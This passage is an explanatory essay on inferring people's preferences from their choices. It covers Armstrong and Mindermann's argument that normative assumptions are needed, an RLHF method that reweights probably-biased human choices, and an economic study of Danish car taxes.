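Behaviour can't determine the sign of the reward, so a further assumption has to. Requiring a positive $\beta$ or a loss below one half means assuming that people tend to choose what they want. Treating a reward as known means assuming what somebody wanted on a particular occasion. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that every method needs a normative assumption of this kind. They ask whether a method could avoid this by treating biases as the best use of a limited brain in the conditions in which humans evolved. This might explain many biases as rational, but it requires the normative assumption that people want roughly what evolution selected for. Armstrong and Mindermann reject that assumption, which would be worse than most.

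Someone could accept all this and still think the necessary assumption is too modest to worry about. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves see "no reason for despair" and hope that a few minimal assumptions will let an observer infer the rest from data.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, offer a practical example. Developers train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers, usually with one fixed $\beta$ for all of them. Horter and colleagues let a second language model estimate the probability $D$ that bias explains a particular choice, and set

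$$\beta = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-m\,(t-D)\big)},$$

where $t$ is a threshold and $m$ controls how sharply $\beta$ falls around it. With $t = 0.5$ and $m = 10$, a choice that is probably biased ($D = 0.9$) gets a $\beta$ of 0.02 and hardly counts, while one that is probably sound ($D = 0.1$) gets 0.98.

They tested this on questions designed to provoke known biases, with simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. Training on this data with a fixed positive $\beta$ teaches a model the bias. With the adjusted $\beta$, the trained models chose the unbiased answer more often. For some kinds of bias, the second language model systematically mistook the unbiased answer for the biased one. Twenty examples with known answers for each kind of bias were enough to find these cases and reverse them.

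A weak assumption can therefore be enough to settle a sign, at least when people agree on the right answer, as they do for Horter and colleagues' questions. One question is whether a woman is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is also a feminist, and nobody who understands probability defends the second answer. It is harder to settle whether a student who takes the cake is weak-willed or just likes cake. Under both explanations the student tends to choose what they want, so assuming this can't decide between them. The observer needs a more specific assumption about what counts as a mistake, and people are less likely to share it.

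The weak assumption thus rules out the reward under which the student wants to fail, but doesn't determine how much the student would give up for the paper. How much this matters depends on what the inferred reward is used for. Rawat and Rust note that researchers who only want to predict behaviour can imitate it without assuming rationality, but can't then say whether a change would leave people better off. They describe a study by Gillingham and colleagues (2022) of the Danish tax on new cars, which had varied too little for past data to show the effect of a cut. Gillingham and colleagues inferred car owners' preferences from what they bought and traded, and concluded that a lower tax on cars and a higher one on petrol would benefit most Danes, raise more revenue and reduce emissions. An economist who thought that buyers underestimate their future fuel costs would infer different preferences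 from the same purchases, and might judge the tax differently.
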